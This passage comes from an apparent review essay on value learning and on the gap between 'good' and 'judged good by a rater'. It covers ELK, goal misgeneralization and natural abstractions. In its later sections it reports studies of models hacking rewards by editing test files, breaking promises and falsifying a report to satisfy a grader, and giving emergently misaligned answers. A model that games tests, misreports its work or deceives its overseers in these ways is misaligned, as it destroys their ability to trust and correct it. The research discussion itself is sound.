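The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on conflict cases. Overall accuracy was the same when the researchers used the balanced labels, rather than the person's judgement, to choose which 55 features to remove. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, and people could interpret almost none of them.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the test on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model in place of the human judge, and improved the biased classifier. Other methods act during training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes ways to stop a language model from learning an unwanted concept by changing its internal activity, reward, input or training data. The designer must identify the concept before using any of these methods.

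SHIFT requires less of the person, who only has to recognise an irrelevant feature when they see it. But it needs a good sparse autoencoder for the model, and the unwanted property has to appear in its own features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that image networks only partly separate misleading features from the rest, and that how much they do so depends on their design.

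The person also needs a clear idea of what the intended property includes. A feature for "she" and "her" is easy to rule out as irrelevant to being a nurse. A feature that responds to the names of antibiotics would be harder to judge in a program that reads medical notes to find tuberculosis. A doctor might reasonably keep it as evidence of the illness, and the program would go on missing untreated patients.

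## The argument that value learning has the same gap

Doctors can define tuberculosis and test for it, so a program that detects it has a definite target. Some AI researchers want to teach systems what people value, which is much harder to specify. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI, 2026) at the Technical University of Munich describes *value alignment* as the effort to align AI technologies with human ethical and social standards. In *value learning*, a system learns those standards from data about people, such as examples of good behaviour or people's ratings of the system's work.

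Researchers turned to data because nobody could write the standards down as a formula. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in 2014 that no programming language has a word for happiness, so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote it would have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) quotes the passage.

A system that learns values from data could be in the same position as the nursery's program. The argument has four premises:

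1. Designers teach the system values by examples or approval.
2. In the training cases, "good" coincides with "judged good by the rater".
3. Labels cannot separate two properties that coincide throughout the training data.
4. A capable agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, will meet or create cases in which the two properties part.

If all four are true, the agent may pursue what a rater would judge good even where it isn't good. The argument doesn't establish that this will happen, because something other than the labels could lead training to the intended property.

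### Happy people and videos of happy people

Stuart Armstrong gives an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview. Suppose engineers train a system on videos of happy people, with sad people as the negative examples. They want the system to make people happy, but "produce videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly. Armstrong calls this the wireheaded solution. *Wireheading* means pursuing the reward signal itself instead of what the signal was supposed to measure.

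Armstrong thinks real happiness would be a close rival to the wireheaded solution. A system with a good model of the world could work out that the videos show actual humans, and human happiness fits the data far better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If designers could rule out the wireheaded solution, they might be able to define happiness just by pointing at some happy people. He said he strongly believed this but had not proved it.

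Armstrong has also explained why pointing can fail. He separates a definition from a *distinction*, a rule that picks out the members of a category only in a particular environment. If the only dogs a child has seen are small and black, and nothing else the child has seen is both, then "small and black" is enough to identify dogs. In the wider world, the same rule would accept black rocks and reject white poodles. A person would extend the concept of a dog to the new animals, but a trained network often keeps applying the distinction.

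Concepts that people have used safely for centuries can break down in the same way. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to restart hearts. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. The paper calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong applies the idea to happiness, which he also takes to be a label for features that usually occur together. A reward that depends on the label becomes ambiguous once the features separate.

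His proposed remedy, *concept extrapolation*, extends a concept to new situations while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For rewards, this has two steps, much like Lee and colleagues' two-headed method. The system first generates several rewards that fit its training data, then asks people which one they meant or finds a compromise.

As one compromise, Armstrong has suggested maximising log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ measures human happiness and R₂ measures the quantity of happy videos. Suppose the system has 100 units of resources, and each unit can add one point to either measure. The sum is highest when the system spends 50 units on each, and it falls without limit as either measure approaches zero. People would get half the happiness they could have had, and the other half of the resources would be wasted on videos. That is much better than maximising the wireheaded reward alone,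 which could leave them with none. The compromise works only if real happiness is one of the candidate rewards.

### Why approval is harder to separate than a red pot

Raters can easily tell happy people from videos of happy people. If engineers show raters a future full of screens but with no people, the raters will presumably reject it, and that rating will separate the two properties. The rating serves the same purpose as a picture of a healthy plant in a red pot. More rated examples can therefore rule out any rival property that raters can recognise.

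The labelled examples cannot rule out the category "the rater will judge this good". At the nursery, staff labelled the plants by sickness, and the colour of the pot happened to match. In value learning, an example is labelled "good" because a rater judged it good, so the label always matches the judgement, however many examples the engineers add.

Suppose raters assess 10,000 answers and consistently misjudge 2 per cent of them, perhaps because they trust confident wording. A rule that predicts the raters' judgements makes no errors on these labels, while a rule that tracks which answers are really good makes 200. With 20,000 answers it makes 400. If the engineers discard every answer that might have fooled someone, both rules make no errors and the labels fit them equally well. The ratings can favour the judgement rule or leave the two tied, but they cannot favour the rule that the designers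 want. (Random slips make no difference, since neither rule can predict them.)

Carnap's linguists could settle what Karl meant by *Pferd* by asking him about a horse with a horn, because they wanted to learn Karl's own usage. Designers who want a system to learn what is good, and not just what people call good, can't settle what is good by asking the rater again.

They can improve the rater's judgement, however. A rater who runs a piece of code before scoring it will make fewer mistakes than one who only reads it. This reduces the number of cases in which "good" and "judged good" differ, but the remaining cases are the ones that would fool a careful rater.

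A third property is whether the computer records a high reward. Engineers calculate the reward from the ratings, so in training a high reward coincides with approval. The two would differ if the system found a way to change the record, much as Petersen's paperclip machine could tape a photograph over its camera.

### A model that reports what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the most detailed version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video.

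A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake would produce a video in which the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to model what the plan does, so its internal state should contain the information that the diamond is gone. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, a component that takes this state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide the right answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened.

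Two different reporters would give these answers. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. The *human simulator* calculates what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| Is the diamond still in the room? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
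| In use: a convincing fake replaces it | no | no | yes |

If the people who label the training cases never make a mistake, the two reporters have the same loss. Otherwise, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two. One idea was for a person to operate the vault and try to fool a second person who watches. The operator would then label the case, knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong. But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would match every label and still fail when the AI system exploits some fact about transistors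 that no human knows.

They also considered using AI assistants to improve people's understanding until they could label those cases too. But training a network may uncover facts about the world more efficiently than any process of explaining them to people, so the predictor could still use facts that people don't understand.

These are worst-case arguments. The researchers reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, because they want methods that will keep working however capable the systems become. Their counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. The researchers thought it plausible at first sight that training would more naturally produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs.

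In 2022 the centre offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Many tried to favour the direct translator without new labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one based on continuity. In its example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer about the last two attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Engineers could therefore penalise sudden changes in the answer. This fails if the predictor stores its information as sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change its internal state but would reverse what it represents, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer suddenly.

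*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests interpreting ratings using a model of what the rater believes. If a rater approves of a plan because she believes the diamond is safe, her approval is evidence that she values a safe diamond, not a reassuring video. A system with a good model of her beliefs could interpret her mistakes correctly. This is a promising reply to the argument, because the system would no longer treat her judgement as a direct measure of what is good. But the designers would then need a correct model of raters' beliefs. The paper proposes getting one from a capable AI model, for example by telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, and assumes that the AI model's concepts translate exactly into the rater's.

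### An agent that chooses its own situations

If conflict cases make up a small share of a classifier's inputs, learning the wrong property will reduce its accuracy only slightly. This assumes that the classifier doesn't influence which inputs it receives. An agent's choices help determine which situations occur, so conflict cases may not stay rare.

Suppose the vault's system can choose from a million plans, ten of which leave a convincing fake in front of the camera. A random sample of 1,000 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of including any of the ten. But the system searches for the plan with the best predicted video. If the honest plans all leave the picture slightly unclear and score at most 0.97, while the fakes score 1.00, the search will choose a fake every time, even if nothing in the system intends to deceive anyone.

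An agent may also be able to create new conflict cases. Franklin and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors and could interfere with those sensors. More capable systems can find more plans of this kind, so this premise becomes more plausible as AI improves.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in November 2025 that the consequences need not be disastrous. He accepts that if a system pursued long-term goals with enormous power, even a slight error in the goals could lead to a nearly worthless future. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or to resist correction. Such a system could have strange motives and still behave safely, just as an image classifier can be reliable without matching human judgement on every picture.

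This reply works best for systems that don't search very hard. A system that follows the instruction "protect the diamond" by searching a million plans for one its rater will approve could still choose a fake. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem, in which a system finds the nearest harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. He also says relying on the strange motives of systems smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous", although he is more hopeful than some that it could work.

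### Wentworth's case that models learn human values anyway

The labels may not have to identify the right property if a model already has a concept of it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts with models trained only to predict. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about the trees, but it would be hard to say which parts of the simulation were trees. Neural networks trained for prediction, by contrast, often have a simple internal signal for "tree", such as the activity of a single neuron.

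Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to someone across a field, because random motion in the air wipes out their effects. A network with limited capacity can predict well if it keeps the summary and drops the rest. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns.

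Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Designers could then train such a system further on data about what people want. Those data would always be a proxy for human values, but the easiest way to predict them might be to use the representation the system already had. He gave this second step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the first did. Overall, he put the chance of success at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

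The second step requires data good enough to point to human values, but not so detailed that the system does better by modelling how people produced the ratings. The method Marty and colleagues used, which compares rules by the length of their descriptions, can illustrate this. Suppose a values rule takes 50 bits to point to the existing representation of values, plus 0.1 bits per example to correct for the raters' systematic mistakes, while a judgement rule takes 450 bits to describe how raters judge. The values rule has the shorter description up to 4,000 examples, and the judgement rule has the shorter one after that. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meet both requirements.

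Ajeya Cotra is more pessimistic. In the *Appendices* to *Without specific countermeasures*, on the blog Cold Takes (2022), she discusses models that do whatever earns the most reward in training. She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming that training falls short of the best possible result in a particular way that researchers understand. Her point applies where raters make systematic mistakes, since otherwise the two rules earn the same reward. Researchers do know of at least one such shortfall. Hermann and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on easily extracted features. If pretraining makes human values easy to extract, this bias could help designers.

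But it could also make approval easy to extract. A model that predicts human text will learn a lot about what people praise, buy and vote for. On Boyd's theory, "judged good by people" is a good candidate for a natural kind because many other facts correlate with it, as they did with treatment for tuberculosis. Wentworth's argument gives as much reason to expect that a model will have this rival concept as that it will have the intended one.

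### Doubts about values as natural abstractions

Wentworth later became more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, giving this a probability of at least 85 per cent. He became less confident that values themselves are, because they can differ so much between cultures.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems will use concepts fundamentally unlike human ones. He thought nearly every technical approach to alignment would fail in that case. Yudkowsky replied that a system might well have a recognisable concept of an electron, but that human values are "heavily reflective concepts", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For instance, a system that never experiences effort may have no concept that matches "easy to understand".

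Other readers answered that a system has to predict people as well as electrons. Knowing the right answers to a maths exam helps predict what students will write, even if they often get them wrong. A contributor to *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* similarly argues that a model of internet text could hardly do without "betrayal", "autonomy" and "fairness", although these concepts aren't well defined. There is some evidence that language models organise concepts as people do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models inferred concepts from descriptions, and the relations between the resulting representations captured human judgements of similarity and category. This makes a total mismatch less likely, but it doesn't show that the concepts will still match in unfamiliar situations.

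Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have since worked out conditions under which a match is certain. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but may use different concepts. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ be a summary of it. The summary is a *natural latent* if

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, and
- either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

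The energy of a gas roughly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from either half of the container, and once you know it, one half gives you almost no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that concepts like this translate from one agent to the other, even if they meet the conditions only approximately.

It is much less clear that a person's values meet these conditions. If someone is honest with her family and dishonest at work, an observer couldn't work out her attitude to honesty by watching her in only one of those settings. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell regarded natural latents as a first foothold and were looking for the next one. A reader objected there that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for humans but not for machines.

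### Having a concept and being moved by it

A system can have a concept of human values without pursuing them, just as a fraudster may understand his victims' values very well without pursuing them. Wentworth writes in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* that the system has to connect its own goals to the concept, not just keep track of "quoted human concepts". Similarly, classifiers in the experiments with spurious features could encode the intended property while their answers followed another one.

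This was also Yudkowsky's second objection to Wentworth. He doubted that current training methods could reliably aim a model at the right concept, even if the model contained it, and he guessed that more of their disagreement was about this. But Wentworth agreed with him, and said that his own hopes mostly depended on finding other ways to set a system's goals.

Carlsmith accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but he thinks the order in which a model acquires them matters. Evolution could not have given people the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean during pretraining, before later training shapes most of their behaviour. Their motives are therefore more likely, though not certain, to form around these concepts.

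Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) goes further, arguing that models absorb standards of conduct from human text and that later training only selects among them. It argues that a model must respond to the difference between a threat and a request, or an excuse and a justification, to use language well, and that such a model probably could not be indifferent to the norms involved. It concedes that modelling norms is not the same as being subject to them, just as an actor can play a saint without being one.

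The essay's main evidence is that recent models fail in human ways. They oversell unfinished work and cut corners under pressure, but they don't appear to pursue coherent alien goals. This is fair evidence against the idea of an alien mind, but much weaker evidence against the argument about approval, because a system that had learned "judged good" instead of "good" would also oversell unfinished work.

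### Values described in words

The first premise was more accurate when Bostrom was writing than it is now. *Alignment is proven tractable* points out that developers can now describe values to a language model in ordinary English. In Constitutional AI, they write a list of principles, and the model uses them to generate its own training data. The model has already learned roughly what "harmful" means from pretraining, so developers don't have to teach it the word through examples. Words can supply information that labels lack, as they did for the text classifiers whose prompts named the intended feature.

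Descriptions narrow the gap without closing it, because some person or program still has to decide during training which answers fit the principles. "Fits the principle" then coincides with "the grader says it fits" except where the grader is wrong, and any systematic mistakes again favour the second property. The post does not claim that the problem is solved, and describes the alignment of language models as very brittle because users can bypass it with deliberate tricks and it sometimes fails without them.

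*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models interpret choices in which a value coincides with a superficial feature. A model read up to 40 examples of one user's choices between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that promoted justice and used informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a formal assistant that promoted justice or an informal one that avoided harm.

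Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models did slightly worse. When the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the deeper value, the figure rose somewhat but stayed below 50 per cent. The models surely had the concepts of harm and justice, so the result shows that having a concept can make little difference when a simpler feature also fits the examples. The models may still have been right about the user, because the examples didn't rule out a user who cared mostly about formality. The test also measured what models predict about other people, not what they would pursue themselves.

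### Whether human values are one kind of thing

The argument assumes there is an intended property for the system to miss. IEAI notes that most deployed AI systems rely on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values. But the two can differ even within one person. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. If a smoker wishes he didn't crave cigarettes, a designer has at least two properties to choose from, the craving and the wish not to have it, and another rater may add more.

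Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, question whether AI systems can be aligned to human values at all. Reaching a fully aligned end state would require listing every possible use and output of a general-purpose model, and there are too many to list. Armstrong also doubts that there is a "true essence of human value" to find. People have fragments of values, formed in different circumstances, that often conflict when anyone tries to make them precise.

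Theories of natural kinds differ on whether human values form a kind. Values probably have no single hidden structure of the sort that Kripke and Putnam had in mind. They might be a kind in Boyd's sense if human nature and upbringing tend to make kindness, fairness and honesty occur together, but such a kind would have vague edges and might change with the society. On Dupré's view, there could be several overlapping kinds, such as what people enjoy, what they approve of and what they would endorse after reflection.

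If so, some conflict cases have no right answer yet, and a system can't be wrong about them until somebody settles them. Armstrong's favourite example is a race of humanoids engineered to want to be slaves but not to enjoy it. Most people's values don't clearly determine what to do about them. Similarly, the nursery's staff had never decided whether a plant with a virus but no symptoms counts as sick.

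This limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the argument needs only some clear cases. Christiano and colleagues deliberately considered only questions with unambiguous answers. People who disagree about almost everything in ethics can still agree that a thief has taken the diamond, and a system would get that wrong if it had learned what raters would believe.

Armstrong finds some hope in the lack of an exact target, since it means nobody has shown alignment to be impossible. He points out that one can follow a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote the sentence did not intend it. He counts this as a successful extension of a value. But if those men had trained a machine by rating its answers, they would probably have marked that extension as a mistake and trained the machine not to make it.

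## Evidence from trained agents and language models

The argument about approval concerns what a system pursues when two goals call for different actions. Researchers have studied this by training systems on cases where two goals coincide, then testing them on cases where the goals differ. Many of these systems learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and a training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely.

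### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

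An agent that had merely become confused would have blundered into the obstacles. This one kept its skills and used them to get somewhere else, which Langosco and colleagues call *goal misgeneralization*. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the second treats it as a device that follows a rule without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

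p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

which means that its paths are more likely under the first explanation. An observer can then estimate which reward R the agent seems to pursue:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R).

Here η(R) is how plausible the goal R was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the path τ. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same paths, so watching the agent there doesn't change their relative plausibility. A path that runs past the coin to the far wall is likely if the goal is "go right" and very unlikely if it is "get the coin".

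The agent might instead have learned "go to the wall", since the coin always stood beside a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues report further experiments that favoured "go right".

The agent still picked up many of the moved coins because they lay in its way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who had not seen the baseline or watched the agent play would have taken 59 per cent for partial success.

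When Langosco and colleagues added conflict cases by putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for moved coins much more often, and more such levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20 per cent of each level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on the location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

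In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This matches the behaviour of the image classifiers that relied more on colour than on shape. Going to the gem is an error only if the designers meant "line", and the training mazes were consistent with both "line" and "yellow object".

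The coin and cheese experiments show that an agent can learn a different category from the intended one. The agent's behaviour is orderly, and a short description of the rival goal predicts it in levels the agent has never seen. Another experiment is less clear evidence of this. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. It may have learned to value keys, or it may only have learned a habit of collecting them, which was always useful in training because keys were scarce.

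### Two beliefs about the grader

Separating a grader's judgement from the designers' wishes is harder than moving a coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the two conflict by changing what the model has learned about its grader. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

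Simply describing the grader's preferences in a prompt would not have worked well. The preferences were false and often implausible, so a model might not have accepted them as true, and it might have recognised the prompt as a test. In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and users as a trap and wrote the code the users wanted.

The researchers instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where the claim was true, then trained the model under study to predict the text. They generated about 4,600 documents from each description of such a world. The documents described only what somebody rewarded or preferred, never how an AI system behaved, so the model could not imitate behaviour from them.

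Most of the claims concerned trivial matters of Python programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a *comprehension*, which does the same in one expression. If a model uses more comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please the users. The researchers met this problem in early tests. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and began using comprehensions.

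They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Writing R for the rate at which a copy uses comprehensions, the gap is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

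The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the users, and near zero for one that favours comprehensions regardless of either. The researchers usually converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting them, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can move only slightly further in that direction.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference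 poorly, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

### Broken promises during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four *checkpoints*, versions saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 only for capabilities. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three matters of style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law.

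The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the model had only been getting better at absorbing documents, it should have become more responsive to all the authorities. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. In this task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the rate at which each copy broke its promise, and the gap in log-odds calculated from these rounded rates:

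| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reading the documents did not make the late checkpoint more likely to break promises. It broke them about as often after the first set of documents as it had before reading any, and less often after the second set. After the second set it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, although the leadership in those documents wanted the task completed, so an observer who saw only this copy would have called it honest.

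At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because honesty came up repeatedly in both. This is a reason to compare the two copies with each other as well as with the original model. The results were similar on a second task, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large gap at the late one.

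Some of the written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In one case, which the researchers selected as a clear example, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It worked out that the grader ran unit tests, which check whether code works, then made the promise and broke it. Its reasoning included the phrase "explicit deception" to describe this.

These results are much better evidence of a different category than a rise in dishonesty would be. The two copies have learned different things about who wants what, and the late checkpoint's behaviour largely follows the grader in both directions. At least on these tasks, it had come to track something close to "what the grader rewards". But the definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*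 describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would fit training equally well. The experiment therefore distinguishes following the grader from following the developer, but it doesn't identify a single goal.

### From editing tests to pleasing graders

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately trained two models on programming problems, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files, an example of *reward hacking* (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend). A model could learn this as a narrow habit, or it could learn more generally to do whatever the grader rewards.

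Højmark and colleagues used the same documents about programming style on these models. The documents did not mention test files or cheating. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to internalise the training more. The large change in gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned the broader property, since a habit of editing test files would not change how a model writes lists.

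The internal activity of other models also provides some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of this activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

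### What limits the o3 result

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that people used. The results also come from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on documents creates a new model, and the researchers did not check broadly for other changes. The documents about one authority might have been more convincing than those about another. That could distort the gap at any one checkpoint, but it would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

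Negative results from this method are hard to interpret because a gap of zero may mean only that the documents failed. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the models used the new information reliably. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, which would show that this kind of training does not always produce one, or the documents may have worked less well on it.

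### Why varied training could favour the grader

More varied levels helped the CoinRun agent because a level with the coin in the middle separates "get the coin" from "go right". More varied training may, however, make reward-seeking more likely. A new programming task with a reliable grader does not separate "do what the developers want" from "do what the grader rewards", but it does penalise habits that work only on particular tasks. This favours a model that works out what each grader rewards.

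Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a mathematical framework for such effects. Its *trait selection decomposition* splits the change in how often a model shows a trait into the contributions of different training pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

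A simpler result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, shows how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. If training reinforces each kind of answer in proportion to its reward w, and z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, the trait's share changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average reward and Cov measures how far reward and trait go together. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. It makes no difference to this sum whether mentioning the grader caused the higher reward.

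*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tested the equation on a small artificial system. Only the quality of an action affected its reward, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the trait but selection *for* quality. A trait cannot spread this way if it never appears in the model's actions, however useful it would be.

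*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, shows more clearly why variety matters. It gives the agent two ways to improve: learning local skills, which are specific to each environment, or reasoning about reward. Each becomes stronger with use, and what the agent learns in one environment partly carries over to others. To use invented numbers, suppose a local skill takes 10 units of practice in each environment, while learning to reason about graders takes 200 units and then works everywhere. Local skills would then take less practice than reasoning about graders across five environments (50 units), but more across fifty (500 units).

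The toy model's conclusion depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps the agent on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as unconnected, although an agent that knows what a grader rewards still has to write the code. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training could favour ordinary competence just as much. These models explain how an agent could learn a grader-based category, but they are not evidence that any particular system has learned one.

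### Insecure code

A narrow set of fine-tuning examples also fits two descriptions, one narrow and one broad. The model's behaviour on other inputs indicates which it has learned.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. Both "writes insecure code" and "is malicious" fit all the examples. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans.

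Betley and colleagues also trained other models as controls. One, trained on secure code, did not become misaligned. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model showed almost no misalignment, so the effect depended on whether the code, in its context, indicated bad intent. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied much more readily than the insecure-code model but was less misaligned on the other questions. The insecure-code model's misalignment was therefore not just a loss of the habit of refusing.

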